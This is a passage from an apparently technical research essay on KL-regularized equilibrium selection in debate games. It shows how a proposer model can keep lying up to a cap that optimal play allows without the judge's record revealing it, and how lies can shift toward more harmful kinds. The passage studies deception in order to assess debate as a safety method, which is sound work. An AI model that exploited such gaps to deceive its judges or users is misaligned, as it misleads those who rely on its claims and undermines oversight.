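When the references are uniform, minimizing divergence is the same as maximizing entropy, so the limit is the maximum-entropy equilibrium. *The Curvature Shadow* (2026) identifies the limit in the same way for games with several decision points, by summing the divergences across those points.

The maximum-entropy equilibrium spreads probability as evenly as optimal play permits, which can still be far from even. In the challenge game, it has the proposer lie a quarter of the time, the most that any equilibrium allows, because lying less often would make the proposer more predictable. A uniform reference gives equal weight to each listed strategy, so whether it is neutral between honesty and lying depends on how the strategies are listed.

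Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) chose the maximum-entropy equilibrium for a different reason in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*. They wanted to rank AI agents in a way that didn't depend on how many weak or near-identical agents the comparison included. In their zero-sum game, two players each choose a distribution over agents, and the payoff is the log-odds that one player's agent beats the other's. Such a game can have many equilibria, so they used the unique symmetric one with the greatest entropy.

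If a single rating explains every result, the maximum-entropy equilibrium is the uniform reference conditioned on the top-rated agents, so it gives each of them equal probability. Balduzzi and colleagues applied the approach to 20 agents on 54 Atari games and found that humans tied with the best AI agents. However, they computed the equilibrium with a linear-programming solver, which doesn't necessarily return the one with maximum entropy.

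They also gave an example in which the selected equilibrium jumps. It adds to the payoffs of rock-paper-scissors ε times the payoffs of a game in which the first agent beats the second and both beat the third. As ε rises to 1/2, the equilibrium moves smoothly to (1/2, 0, 1/2), but just above 1/2 it is (1, 0, 0). At exactly 1/2, every point on the segment between these two is an equilibrium, and the maximum-entropy rule selects (1/2, 0, 1/2). The challenge game behaves similarly when the payoff for an accepted lie passes through zero. In both cases, the equilibrium that the limit selects at the exact tie is a poor guide to games on one side of it.

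### Strategies that the reference never uses

A strategy with zero reference probability has an infinite penalty at every positive temperature, so the player never uses it. The theorem then applies to the smaller game without that strategy, and the limit is a pair of projections onto the smaller game's optimal sets. This pair may not be a Nash equilibrium of the full game.

In the variant of the challenge game where an accepted lie earns the proposer 1, the only equilibrium includes lying. But a proposer whose reference gives lying zero probability is honest at every temperature, and the critic's challenge rate goes to zero. The proposer could then gain by lying in the full game, but the infinite penalty prevents it. A full-support reference can't remove lying from this game.

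Gaps in the critic's reference can change how often the proposer lies. Suppose the critic's reference never challenges in the original challenge game. Every lying rate then earns the proposer 0, so the proposer has no reason to leave its own reference. If that reference lies half the time, the proposer will too, at every temperature, and a critic who was free to challenge could gain 1 per debate. Giving challenges even a tiny reference probability restores the limiting lying rate of 1/4, although the proposer may come close to it only at very low temperatures.

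### Earlier versions of the idea

Csiszar described the projection but did not study games or vanishing penalties. Optimization researchers first used the penalty in linear programming, which minimizes a linear cost c'x subject to linear constraints. According to Weed's *An explicit analysis of the entropic penalty in linear programming* (2018), Fang proposed in 1992 subtracting a small multiple of the entropy from the cost. Two years later, Cominetti and San Martín showed that the penalized solution approaches an optimal solution exponentially fast, and Weed made the rate explicit.

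One of Weed's simpler inequalities also identifies the limit. Let x_τ minimize c'x − τH(x), and let x* be any solution with the lowest cost. Then

c'x_τ − τH(x_τ) ≤ c'x* − τH(x*).

Since c'x_τ can't be lower than c'x*, H(x_τ) must be at least H(x*) for every optimal solution x*. The limit of the penalized solution x_τ is therefore the optimal solution with the most entropy. The proof for games follows the same plan.

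Leal regards the result for matrix games as expected because a linear program can solve a matrix game. This is a good reason, but a linear program has one decision-maker and fixed constraints, while each player in the regularized game faces an opponent whose strategy also changes with the temperature. Comparing x*'Ay_τ and x_τ'Ay* with v is the extra step that accounts for this change.

The same rule appears in optimal transport, the study of how to move mass from one distribution to another at the lowest total cost. Several plans can tie for the lowest cost, for example when shipping goods from warehouses to shops. Nutz and Zhong (2026), in *Entropic regularization of Monge's problem*, describe it as well known that, with finitely many locations, entropic regularization selects the lowest-cost plan that has the smallest relative entropy (another name for KL divergence). They call this a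 two-stage optimization, in which the first stage finds all the lowest-cost plans and the second minimizes relative entropy among them.

The two stages can fail to separate when mass is spread continuously over space. *Entropic selection for optimal transport on the line with distance cost* (2025) described the general problem of finding the limit as open and studied the case of a line. Nutz and Zhong solved the problem in two or more dimensions when the cost is ordinary distance and the two distributions are smooth and don't overlap. In this setting, every minimum-cost plan moves mass only along particular lines and has infinite relative entropy. The penalized plan must spread mass slightly around those lines, and the cost of that spreading affects which plan it approaches.

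The same difficulty can arise in games with a continuum of strategies. If every Nash equilibrium has infinite divergence from the references, the right-hand side of the bound in the proof is infinite and the bound rules nothing out. In *Entropic Mean-Field Min-Max Problems via Best Response Flow*, Lascu, Majka and Szpruch (2023) proved that games with a continuum of strategies and a KL penalty for each player have a unique regularized equilibrium, whose penalized payoff converges to the value of the original game. This convergence doesn't determine which Nash equilibrium the players approach, because all of them have the same value.

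Game theorists have used this limit to choose between equilibria since McKelvey and Palfrey introduced the logit form of their model in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (1995). The paper showed that logit equilibria approach a subset of the Nash equilibria as players' errors vanish, and that this selects a unique equilibrium in generic games, meaning games without special coincidences among their payoffs. Almost every zero-sum game has only one equilibrium, so the zero-sum games in which selection matters are not generic, but the projection theorem covers them.

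Later work often does not identify the selected equilibrium. For example, *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2024) notes only that the regularized equilibrium approximates a Nash equilibrium as the temperature approaches zero. This result is enough for computing the value or an unexploitable strategy.

Some game theorists want the selected equilibrium to be perfect, meaning roughly that each strategy remains a best reply when opponents occasionally make mistakes. The logit limit does not guarantee this, so *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (Hou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a perturbed version of the logit model whose limits are perfect. In the challenge game, complete honesty is the only perfect equilibrium, because lying pays less than honesty when the opponent sometimes challenges by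 mistake. The ordinary logit limit with uniform references instead selects the equilibrium with the most lying.

### What the theorem assumes about play

The theorem concerns exact equilibria of a sequence of penalized games, with the same references at every temperature. A learning algorithm may solve each penalized game only approximately, or change the references as it runs.

Approximate solutions reach the same limit if their errors shrink faster than the temperature. Suppose neither player can improve the penalized payoff by more than δ. The same proof then gives

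KL(x||x0) + KL(y||y0) ≤ KL(x*||x0) + KL(y*||y0) + 2δ/τ.

If δ/τ goes to zero, the extra term disappears and the limit is still the pair of projections. If δ shrinks only in proportion to τ, this can fail. At a Nash equilibrium (x*, y*) of the original game, the first player can improve the penalized payoff by at most τ KL(x*||x0), and the second by at most τ KL(y*||y0). Every Nash equilibrium is therefore an approximate solution of the penalized game, with an error proportional to τ. Nutz and Zhong found the same threshold in their transport problem.

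Changing the references can change the limit even if the players solve every penalized game exactly. Suppose the players in the challenge game begin with uniform references and reach the regularized equilibrium at temperature 1, where the proposer lies about 16% of the time. If they adopt these strategies as new references and lower the temperature to zero, the proposer's lying rate converges to the same 16%, because that rate is already optimal. If they had kept the uniform references, it would have converged to 25%.

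Several self-play algorithms update their references this way. In *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, Leal (2026) tests the conjecture that these algorithms still approach the projection of the initial reference, and calls the rule an unproven approximation for them. The theorem for matrix games with fixed references doesn't depend on that conjecture.

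## Does the limit favor honest play or occasional deception?

The limit can be completely honest or as deceptive as optimal play allows, depending on the proposer's reference policy. If the reference lies with probability p0 in the challenge game, the selected lying rate is

p = min(p0, 1/4).

This follows from the theorem. A reference rate p0 of 1/4 or less is already optimal, so it is its own projection. If p0 is higher, the divergence keeps falling as the rate rises to 1/4, so 1/4 is the closest optimal rate.

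References that lie 0%, 10% and 50% of the time therefore lead to lying rates of 0%, 10% and 25%, where 25% is the highest rate in any equilibrium of the game. Out of 10,000 claims, the critic accepts 0, 1,000 and 2,500 false ones, respectively.

References that lie 99% and 30% of the time both lead to a limit that lies 25% of the time, so making a very dishonest reference somewhat more honest doesn't change the limit. Once the reference lies less than 25% of the time, any further reduction lowers the limit's lying rate by the same amount. The limit is completely honest only if the reference never lies. Language models don't quite meet this condition because they choose each word from a softmax, which gives every possible text, including false ones, at least a tiny probability.

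The 1/4 cap comes from the payoffs. If the critic loses b for an unfounded challenge and gains k for a justified one, the proposer's payoff is q(b − (b + k)p), so the highest optimal lying rate is b/(b + k). With b = 1 and k = 1, the cap is 1/2, so if the reference strategy lies half the time, the limit does too.

The same pattern holds in other games. The limit removes a lie completely only if no optimal strategy uses it. If optimal play caps how often a lie can occur, the limit reduces the lie's frequency no further than that cap. Lies that stay within what optimal play allows keep their reference odds against honesty.

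### Why small mistakes don't remove the lies

This result is surprising because honesty weakly dominates lying, meaning it never earns less and sometimes earns more. According to *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015), many game theorists consider it irrational to choose a weakly dominated strategy.

Reinhard Selten's perfect equilibrium (1975), also called trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, excludes such choices. An equilibrium is perfect if it is the limit of a sequence of strategy pairs that give every action positive probability, and each player's equilibrium strategy is a best reply to the opponent's strategy in every pair of the sequence.

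If the critic challenges by mistake with probability ε, a proposer with lying rate p earns ε(1 − 4p). Complete honesty is the only best reply for any ε > 0, so it is the only perfect equilibrium. *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (Flesch, Kops and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, under a mild condition, a player who has a dominant strategy uses one in every perfect equilibrium. *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (Blume and Meier, 2019) points out that perfect equilibria exclude weakly dominated strategies when players choose whole strategies at once, but not always in games with several moves where mistakes occur move by move.

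The regularized equilibria look like exactly the kind of sequence that Selten had in mind. At every positive temperature the critic challenges with positive probability, so lying earns less than honesty. Yet the lies survive in the limit, because a proposer who pays a KL penalty doesn't respond fully to a small loss. The softmax equation for the proposer is

p/(1 − p) = p0/(1 − p0) × exp(−4q/τ),

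where q is the critic's challenge rate. The average loss from lying is 4q, and its effect on the odds depends on 4q/τ. Lying becomes less common in the limit only if this ratio stays above zero.

Take a reference that lies 10% of the time. The exponential factor is never above 1, so the proposer's lying rate is never above 10%, and an extra challenge costs the critic at least 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.6 on average. With a uniform reference for the critic, the softmax equation gives

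q/(1 − q) = exp(−(1 − 4p)/τ) ≤ exp(−0.6/τ).

At temperature 0.1, the ratio 4q/τ is about 0.08, which lowers the odds of lying by about 7%. At temperature 0.05, the ratio is about 0.0005, and the odds are almost the same as in the reference. For any p0 below 1/4, q shrinks like exp(−(1 − 4p0)/τ) as τ falls, so the reduction in the odds of lying also vanishes.

In the quantal response model, errors that greatly reduce a player's payoff are less likely than errors that reduce it slightly (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018, *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*). An unfounded challenge greatly reduces the critic's payoff, so it soon becomes very rare. Because such challenges are rare, lying reduces the proposer's payoff only slightly, so it persists.

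When the reference lies more than a quarter of the time, the challenge rate falls only in proportion to τ, so the push to lie less remains. But it can't take the lying rate below 1/4, because challenges would then become exponentially rare again and the penalty would pull the proposer back toward the reference.

Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978), a stricter concept than perfect equilibrium, also selects complete honesty here, even though it requires mistakes with larger losses to be much rarer than those with smaller ones. So perfect equilibrium gives a different answer from the limit not only because it lets the critic make large mistakes too often. *Empirical equilibrium* (Velez and Brown, 2018) defines proper equilibrium so that an action that earns less than another, by any amount, can have at most 1/λ times the other's probability, where λ goes to infinity. A lie that loses the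 proposer a billionth of a point must therefore become as rare as one that loses a whole point. Under a KL penalty, a loss of a billionth hardly changes the proposer's behavior unless the temperature is similarly small.

An entropy penalty can select honesty if it applies only to mistakes. *Entropy control costs and entropic equilibria* (Stahl, 1990) presents a model in which each player chooses an intended strategy and a distribution of errors, which has a small weight ε. Players are penalized for making their errors less random, but not for their choice of intended strategy. Stahl shows that as ε goes to zero, every limit is a perfect equilibrium. In the challenge game, the proposer's intended strategy would be complete honesty, because there is always some chance of a mistaken challenge and no penalty for departing from a reference strategy. The KL penalty studied here instead applies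 to the proposer's whole strategy, including the choice of whether to lie.

Game theorists have known for decades that weakly dominated actions can remain in the equilibrium reached as noise vanishes. Van Damme (1987), in *Control Costs*, studied games in which players must spend effort to avoid mistakes, and asked which equilibria remain when avoiding mistakes takes almost no effort. Velez and Brown credit van Damme, along with McKelvey and Palfrey, with examples of weakly dominated actions remaining in the limit.

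They also give their own example, which is similar to the challenge game but not zero-sum. Player 1 chooses a row, player 2 chooses a column, and each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Bottom | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

Left always gives player 2 at least 1 more than Right, so Right becomes exponentially rare with softmax play. Against Left, player 1 gets 2 from either row, although Bottom is worse against Right. From a uniform reference, player 1 ends up choosing Bottom half the time. No cap applies here because player 2 gains nothing by punishing Bottom.

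Velez and Brown propose keeping every equilibrium that is a limit of behavior in which players choose one action more often than another only if the first earns more. In their example, this rule excludes the equilibria in which player 1 chooses Bottom more than half the time. It excludes none in the challenge game, because the proposer is honest at least three-quarters of the time in every equilibrium.

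They tolerate weakly dominated actions because people choose them. They cite experiments in which many participants misreport their preferences even though truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, and similar findings from school and career choices. This evidence is about people, not language models, but it counts against treating perfection as a general prediction of how imperfect players behave.

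### How much reassurance an honest reference gives

One can read the formula min(p0, 1/4) as good news, because the proposer is never more deceptive than its reference, in the limit or at any positive temperature. Lying never has a higher payoff than honesty, so the softmax equation never raises the odds of lying. A developer who starts with a model that lies in one claim in a thousand won't end up with one that lies in a quarter of them, even though the equilibrium with that much lying is equally optimal.

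However, the guarantee depends on honesty dominating lying. In the variant of the challenge game where an accepted lie earns the proposer 1, it no longer does, and the only equilibrium has a lying rate of 20%. The limit therefore has that rate even if the reference lies only 1% of the time.

The formula also means that optimizing harder doesn't remove the lying in a reference, and can increase it. With uniform references, the proposer lies about 16% of the time at temperature 1 and 25% of the time in the limit. Lowering the temperature gives winning more weight relative to staying close to the reference, for the critic as well as the proposer. The critic therefore stops making the challenges that gave honesty, the dominant strategy, its advantage.

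Leal draws a related lesson for reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers usually justify the KL penalty as a way to keep training stable. Leal argues that when several policies earn the same reward, the penalty also determines which one training reaches. A developer who chooses a starting model for debate then also influences how often the trained model lies, perhaps without knowing it.

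The guarantee is useful if the developer can measure the reference's lying rate and the rate is low. But Irving and his coauthors proposed debate for questions that a human judge can't answer alone, and on those questions the reference's lying rate is hard to measure. In the challenge game, debate lowers the rate to 25% if it starts higher, and otherwise doesn't change it.

### A lie can become more common

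With more than two actions, a particular lie can become more common than it was in the reference, even when honesty weakly dominates every lie. Suppose the proposer can report a medicine's risk honestly, overstate it, or understate it. The critic can accept the report, challenge it as too high, or challenge it as too low.

| | Accept | Challenge as too high | Challenge as too low |
|---|---|---|---|
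| Honest | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Overstate | 0 | −3 | +1 |
| Understate | 0 | +1 | −3 |

The proposer can guarantee 0 by overstating and understating at most 25% of the time each. Suppose the reference is honest 40% of the time, overstates 50% of the time and understates 10% of the time. Only overstatement is above its cap, so the projection lowers it to 25%. The remaining 75% is split between honesty and understatement in their reference ratio of 4 to 1, which gives 60% honesty and 15% understatement.

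| | Reference | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 40% | 60% |
| Overstate | 50% | 25% |
| Understate | 10% | 15% |

Understatement becomes 50% more common. Nearly all of the critic's remaining challenges are that the reported risk is too high, and these work no better against an understated risk than against an honest report. Regularization therefore shifts probability away from overstatement without favoring either honesty or understatement.

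Total lying falls from 60% under the reference to 40% in the limit, but the harm can still increase. If overstating the risk does 1 unit of harm and understating it does 10, the average harm per report rises from 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 under the reference to 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75 in the limit.

Total lying can't rise in this example because the only honest action weakly dominates both lies, so its odds against each of them never fall. With several honest actions, total lying can rise. Suppose the proposer can state the truth clearly or in a muddled way, and the judge marks down muddled claims.

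| | Critic accepts | Critic challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, clear | 0 | +1 |
| Honest, muddled | −1 | 0 |
| Lie | 0 | −3 |

The clear honest claim weakly dominates everything else, and no optimal strategy uses the muddled one. If the reference gives 36% to clear honesty, 60% to muddled honesty and 4% to the lie, the limit removes the muddled claims and rescales the rest to 90% clear honesty and 10% lying. The proposer lies two and a half times as often as under the reference, but 10% is below the cap of 25%.

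This seems the more worrying of the two examples for debate, because true explanations of difficult questions are often awkward, and a judge who penalizes awkwardness would remove some of them. A developer would therefore need to know the reference's overall lying rate, which honest arguments can win, and which lies do as well as those arguments.

### What selection costs the judge and the user

The debaters lose nothing by reaching a deceptive equilibrium, so a developer who monitors only win rates and exploitability can't tell how often the proposer lies. The judge's record doesn't help either, because it shows accepted claims and no challenges in every case.

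Leal's experiments confirm the tie and measure how much selection matters against weaker opponents. In Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card poker game, Leal steered training toward nine different equilibria. Against an opponent who replied perfectly, the first player's average payoff was about −1/18 in all nine. In earlier experiments, Leal tested equilibrium strategies from different algorithms against opponents who folded or called too often. The payoffs differed by at most 0.018 in Kuhn poker and by less than 0.008 in the simple matrix games.

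In Kuhn poker, the strategy closer to maximum entropy did at least as well against every flawed opponent that Leal tried. In the challenge game, however, an honest proposer gains from mistaken challenges and the maximum-entropy proposer does not. So maximum entropy isn't a generally safe choice, even for the player who uses it.

These are all payoffs to the players. A user who relies on the proposer's claims can lose much more, and the payoff matrix doesn't include that loss. Suppose the user gains 1 by acting on a true claim and loses 5 by acting on a false one. If the proposer lies with probability p, the user's average gain is (1 − p) − 5p = 1 − 6p.

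| Reference lying rate | Selected lying rate | Proposer's payoff | User's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | +1.0 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | +0.4 |
| 50% | 25% | 0 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the user would do better to ignore the debate. The break-even lying rate, 1/6, is inside the optimal range, so the choice of equilibrium determines whether the system's answers are worth using.

The limit can also leave lies concentrated on one sensitive topic. Suppose 5% of questions concern such a topic, and the reference lies on 60% of those questions and 1% of the others, or about 4% overall. If the critic treats all questions alike, optimal play limits only the overall rate, so the reference is already optimal and the limit leaves it unchanged, including its 60% lying rate on the sensitive topic. If the critic can recognize the topic and adjust its challenges, each topic becomes a separate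 challenge game, and the lying rate on the sensitive one falls to 25%.

The safety case by Buhl and colleagues covers only settings where a few errors can do little damage. It proposes continuing debate training during deployment, so that the system faces the same pressure toward truthfulness as before. In the challenge game, that pressure is zero for any lying rate below the cap. Further training with the same rewards and reference could stop the rate from drifting above 25%, but it wouldn't reduce a rate of 10%.

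Research papers that the system writes face a stricter check. Each paper is debated several times and used only if it passes every time. How well this works depends on how the debater randomizes. If the debater defends a flawed paper with probability 1/4, independently in each debate, only about one flawed paper in a thousand survives five debates. But if it always defends the same quarter of flawed papers, all of those pass, however many times they are debated. A critic who can't tell the papers apart faces the same average lying rate either way, so the debater has no reason within the game to prefer one pattern, and the limit again follows the reference.

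## How small must the temperature be for the limit to describe play?

How small the temperature must be depends heavily on the reference policy. In the challenge game, if the proposer's reference lies half the time, the lying rate stays within one percentage point of its limit only at temperatures below about 0.006. If the reference lies 10% of the time, any temperature below about 0.11 is low enough. These thresholds are for payoffs from −3 to +1. If a judge's scores ran from 0 to 1 instead, both would be a quarter as large.

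### The challenge game at positive temperatures

Taking logarithms in the proposer's softmax equation gives the challenge rate q in terms of the lying rate p:

q = (τ/4) × [log(p0/(1 − p0)) − log(p/(1 − p))].

Substituting this into the critic's equation leaves one equation in p, which is easy to solve numerically. The table gives the solutions for a proposer whose reference lies 50% of the time and one whose reference lies 10% of the time. The critic's reference challenges half the time in both cases.

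| Temperature | Lying rate (reference 50%) | Challenge rate (reference 50%) | Lying rate (reference 10%) | Challenge rate (reference 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.1% | 52.7% | 5.8% | 43.6% |
| 1 | 16.1% | 41.2% | 3.3% | 29.6% |
| 0.3 | 12.0% | 15.0% | 4.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.1 | 17.0% | 4.0% | 9.3% | 0.19% |
| 0.03 | 21.5% | 0.97% | 10.0% | under 0.001% |
| 0.01 | 23.5% | 0.29% | 10.0% | under 0.001% |
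| 0.001 | 24.8% | 0.03% | 10.0% | under 0.001% |
| Limit | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

In both cases the lying rate falls and then rises again as the temperature τ drops. The incentive not to lie depends on 4q/τ, where q is the probability that the critic challenges and 4q is the average loss from lying. At high temperatures the critic challenges about half the time whatever happens, so 4q/τ is about 2/τ and grows as τ falls. At lower temperatures the critic starts to respond to the loss from unfounded challenges, and q falls faster than τ, so 4q/τ shrinks and the lying rate rises.

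For the proposer with the 50% reference, the pressure is greatest at a temperature of about 0.42. At that temperature, the critic challenges 21.5% of the time and the proposer lies 11.4% of the time, less than half as often as in the limit. The proposer with the 10% reference lies least often near a temperature of 0.7, about 3% of the time.

A debate that ends in an accepted lie harms the user. With the 50% reference, the share of such debates falls to about 8.5% at temperature 0.6 and then rises to 25% in the limit. A developer who tested only temperatures from 3 down to 0.4 would see lying fall by two-thirds and the harm apparently shrink, and might expect lying to keep falling.

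### Two speeds of convergence

If the reference lying rate p0 is below 1/4, the lying rate approaches its limit exponentially fast. As with the 10% reference earlier, the challenge rate is at most exp(−(1 − 4p0)/τ), so the log-odds of lying are below their reference value by at most 4/τ times this. Converting log-odds to probabilities gives

p0 − p ≤ p0(1 − p0) × (4/τ) × exp(−(1 − 4p0)/τ).

For p0 = 0.1, the bound is 0.9 percentage points at temperature 0.1 and 0.004 points at temperature 0.05. The closer p0 is to 1/4, the lower the temperature must be for the exponential to make the bound small, because the critic loses less from an unfounded challenge. At p0 = 0.24 that loss, 1 − 4p0, is 0.04, so the temperature has to be well below 0.04.

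Convergence is much slower if p0 is above 1/4. The limit is then on the boundary of the optimal set, and the proposer stays there only if the critic keeps pushing. Moving the odds of lying from p0/(1 − p0) down to 1/3 takes a log-odds change of k = log(3p0/(1 − p0)), so 4q/τ must approach k. The critic's challenge rate is therefore about kτ/4. But the critic's softmax equation produces a rate this high only if challenging is almost free, which requires 1 − 4p to be about τ log(4/(kτ)). Solving for p gives

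p ≈ 1/4 − (τ/4) × log(4/(kτ)).

The shortfall is of order τ log(1/τ), so cutting the temperature tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001, reduces it only about sevenfold. With p0 = 1/2, k = log 3 ≈ 1.1, and the formula gives 23.5% at temperature 0.01 and 24.8% at 0.001, matching the table.

Convergence is even slower when the reference lies exactly a quarter of the time, although that is also the limiting rate. At temperature 0.01, the equilibrium lying rate is 23.0% with this reference, compared with 23.5% with the reference that lies half the time. The formula above does not apply here because k is zero, but the shortfall is still of order τ log(1/τ), with a constant about twice as large.

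The two speeds differ because the equilibrium is quasi-strict in only one of the two cases. An equilibrium is quasi-strict if every action a player leaves unused is strictly worse than the actions the player uses. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) proves that if regularized equilibria converge to a quasi-strict equilibrium, the probability of the unused actions vanishes faster than the temperature τ. When the proposer lies 10% of the time, challenging is strictly worse for the critic, so the equilibrium is quasi-strict. When the proposer lies 25% of the time, the critic never challenges, but challenging would be no worse, so the equilibrium isn't quasi-strict and challenges vanish only in proportion to τ.

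How play approaches the limit also depends on the critic's reference. Suppose it gives challenging a probability of one in a million, and the proposer's reference gives lying a probability of one half. The proposer then lies 46% of the time at temperature 0.1 and 27% at temperature 0.01. If the critic's reference were uniform, those rates would be 17% and 23.5%. With the one-in-a-million reference, the lying rate falls toward 25% as the temperature drops, instead of rising toward it, because the proposer has to lie more than a quarter of the time before the critic challenges often enough to deter lying.

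### Why bounds for a single decision-maker don't carry over

For linear programs, Weed gives an explicit temperature below which the penalized solution is nearly optimal. The bound uses three numbers:

- Δ is the difference in cost between the best corner of the feasible set and the next-best corner that isn't tied with it.
- R1 is the largest sum of coordinates of any feasible point, which is 1 for probabilities.
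- RH is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the feasible set.

If τ is at most Δ/(R1 + RH), the penalized solution costs more than the optimum by at most

Δ × exp(−Δ/(R1 τ) + (R1 + RH)/R1).

The proof is short when the feasible points are probability distributions. We can write the penalized solution as a mixture that puts weight γ on suboptimal corners and the rest on optimal ones. The mixture's excess cost is at least γΔ. It is also at most τ times the entropy the mixture gains over its optimal part, because otherwise the optimal part alone would have a better penalized objective. This entropy gain is at most γRH plus the entropy of a coin with bias γ, and the coin's entropy is at most γ(log(1/γ) + 1). Combining these bounds and dividing by γ gives γ ≤ exp(−Δ/τ + 1 + RH).

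A temperature several times smaller than the payoff gap can still be too high when there are many alternatives, because RH grows with their number. Weed's test case has one good action and many equally bad ones. With 1,000 actions and a temperature of Δ/4.6, the player chooses the good action only 9% of the time, because the small probabilities of the 999 bad actions add up. This rises to 73% at Weed's threshold, about Δ/7.9, and to 99.9% at Δ/14.

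Weed's result bounds the distance to the set of all optimal solutions, so it doesn't show how quickly play approaches the selected one. *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients* (Müller, Çayci and Montúfar, 2024) proves exponential convergence to the KL projection itself. It also improves the exponent by using the rise in cost per unit of probability moved instead of the total difference in cost between corners. If the constraints fix 90% of the probability and a player can move only the other 10%, the new exponent can be ten times Weed's. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) finds the same exponential rate for one agent making a sequence of decisions. Earlier estimates of the error in that setting were proportional to τ. The paper also proves a lower bound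 showing that the exponent can't be improved.

All these results assume fixed payoffs as the temperature falls, but in a game the payoffs change with the opponent's strategy. The proposer's payoff gap between honesty and lying is 4q, and q goes to zero as the temperature does. With the 50% reference, 4q/τ approaches 1.1 at low temperatures, which is below the minimum of 1 + log 2 (about 1.7) that Weed's condition requires, so the bound does not apply near the limit.

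If the critic always challenged 1% of the time, the gap would stay at 0.04 and the proposer would face an ordinary linear program whose only solution is complete honesty. With the 50% reference, the proposer would then lie 1.8% of the time at temperature 0.01 and almost never at 0.001. Against the regularized critic, the proposer lies 23.5% of the time at temperature 0.01 and 24.8% at 0.001.

The slow convergence also comes from the critic's penalty. If the critic had no penalty and the proposer's reference put probability 1/2 on lying, the proposer would lie exactly 25% of the time at every temperature below about 3.6. Lying more often would lower its payoff by 4 per unit of added probability but reduce its penalty by at most τ log 3 per unit.

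### Being close to equilibrium is a different question

Nguyen, Iverson and colleagues (2026), in *Tight rates of approximation of mixed Nash equilibria by entropy regularization*, bound how far a regularized equilibrium can be from optimal play. They prove that in zero-sum games with uniform references, where the players have M and N strategies, the worst-case exploitability is of order τ(log M + log N). The upper bound is the familiar one from the penalty for switching. They add a matching lower bound, so no better guarantee of this form holds for every finite game. Their method splits the worst case into two separate problems, each about how tightly one player's softmax concentrates on its best actions.

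All Nash equilibria have zero exploitability, so this bound doesn't measure how close play is to the selected one. With the 50% reference, exploitability in the challenge game equals the challenge rate at any temperature below about 1.8. At temperature 0.03, exploitability is already under 0.01, but the lying rate is still 3.5 percentage points below its limit.

In *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, Cen, Wei and Chi (2021) use the same kind of bound to choose a temperature. To get exploitability below ε, they set τ = ε / (4(log M + log N)). For ε = 0.01 in the challenge game, this gives a temperature of about 0.0018, and the exact regularized equilibrium there has a lying rate of 24.7%. This rate is close to the limit only because the formula is conservative, giving an exploitability of about 0.0005 when the target was 0.01. Lower temperatures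 also take more computation, since the number of steps their algorithms need grows in proportion to the largest payoff divided by τ. Leal found that some other solvers become unstable when the penalty is weak.

### Near-ties

Real payoffs are rarely exactly equal, so a temperature can also be too low for the tied game to be a good model. Suppose an accepted lie costs the proposer a small amount δ. When challenges are negligible, the softmax equation gives

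odds of lying = reference odds × exp(−δ/τ).

If τ is much larger than δ, the exponential is close to 1 and the proposer behaves as if lying and honesty had equal payoffs. If τ is much smaller than δ, the proposer almost never lies, but the probability of lying stays above zero because a KL penalty toward a full-support reference keeps every action's probability positive. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) relies on this property to rule out a generator that collapses onto a few outputs.

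The next table compares the original challenge game with one in which an accepted lie carries a penalty of 0.01. In both games, the proposer's reference lies half the time.

| Temperature | Lying rate, exact tie | Lying rate, accepted lie costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.0% | 16.9% |
| 0.03 | 21.5% | 21.4% |
| 0.01 | 23.5% | 23.2% |
| 0.003 | 24.5% | 3.4% |
| 0.001 | 24.8% | 0.005% |

Only complete honesty is optimal in the second game, but as the temperature falls to 0.01, the lying rate still climbs toward 25%, almost exactly as it does in the tied game. The rate collapses once the temperature drops below δ/log 3, or about 0.009. Below that temperature, exp(−δ/τ) is less than 1/3, so the penalty for lying is enough to keep the rate under 25% without the critic.

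A bias in favor of lies has the opposite effect. If an accepted lie earns 0.01 and the reference lies 10% of the time, the proposer lies 10.0% of the time at temperature 0.1, 13.4% at 0.03 and 22.6% at 0.01. The equilibrium rate is 24.9%. So if the proposer is fairly honest at temperature 0.1, a developer can't conclude that it will stay that way at 0.01.

The tied game is therefore a good guide only at temperatures low enough for its play to be close to the limit but still at or above δ. Such temperatures don't always exist. If the penalty for an accepted lie is 0.1 instead of 0.01, the lying rate stays at or below about 16% at all temperatures below 1, because the penalty begins to suppress lying before the critic has stopped challenging.

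Near-ties cause the same problem in linear programs. Weed calls the gap Δ "brittle" because a single corner that is almost optimal can make it tiny and the bound useless. One can instead choose a tolerance and count every corner within it as optimal. The bound then uses the larger gap between this group and the remaining corners. This adds an error no bigger than the tolerance. A player can therefore settle on a group of good strategies at a moderate temperature, but on the best one within it only at a much lower temperature.

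Very low temperatures magnify small differences in reward, including ones that come from the limitations of the model being trained. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a language model that earns a reward for any valid answer. In the ideal limit, the model would keep the base model's odds among valid answers. But a real model that spreads its probability over many valid answers will sometimes produce an invalid one, which rarely happens if it repeats a single memorized answer. Suppose the varied model is valid 98% of the time with a divergence of 1 from the base model, and the repetitive model is valid 99.9% of the time with a divergence of 6. The repetitive model then scores higher at any temperature below 0.019/5, or about 0.004. The paper predicts that training at a low temperature will drive models with these limitations toward a few answers.

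## Do other penalties or unequal temperatures select another equilibrium?

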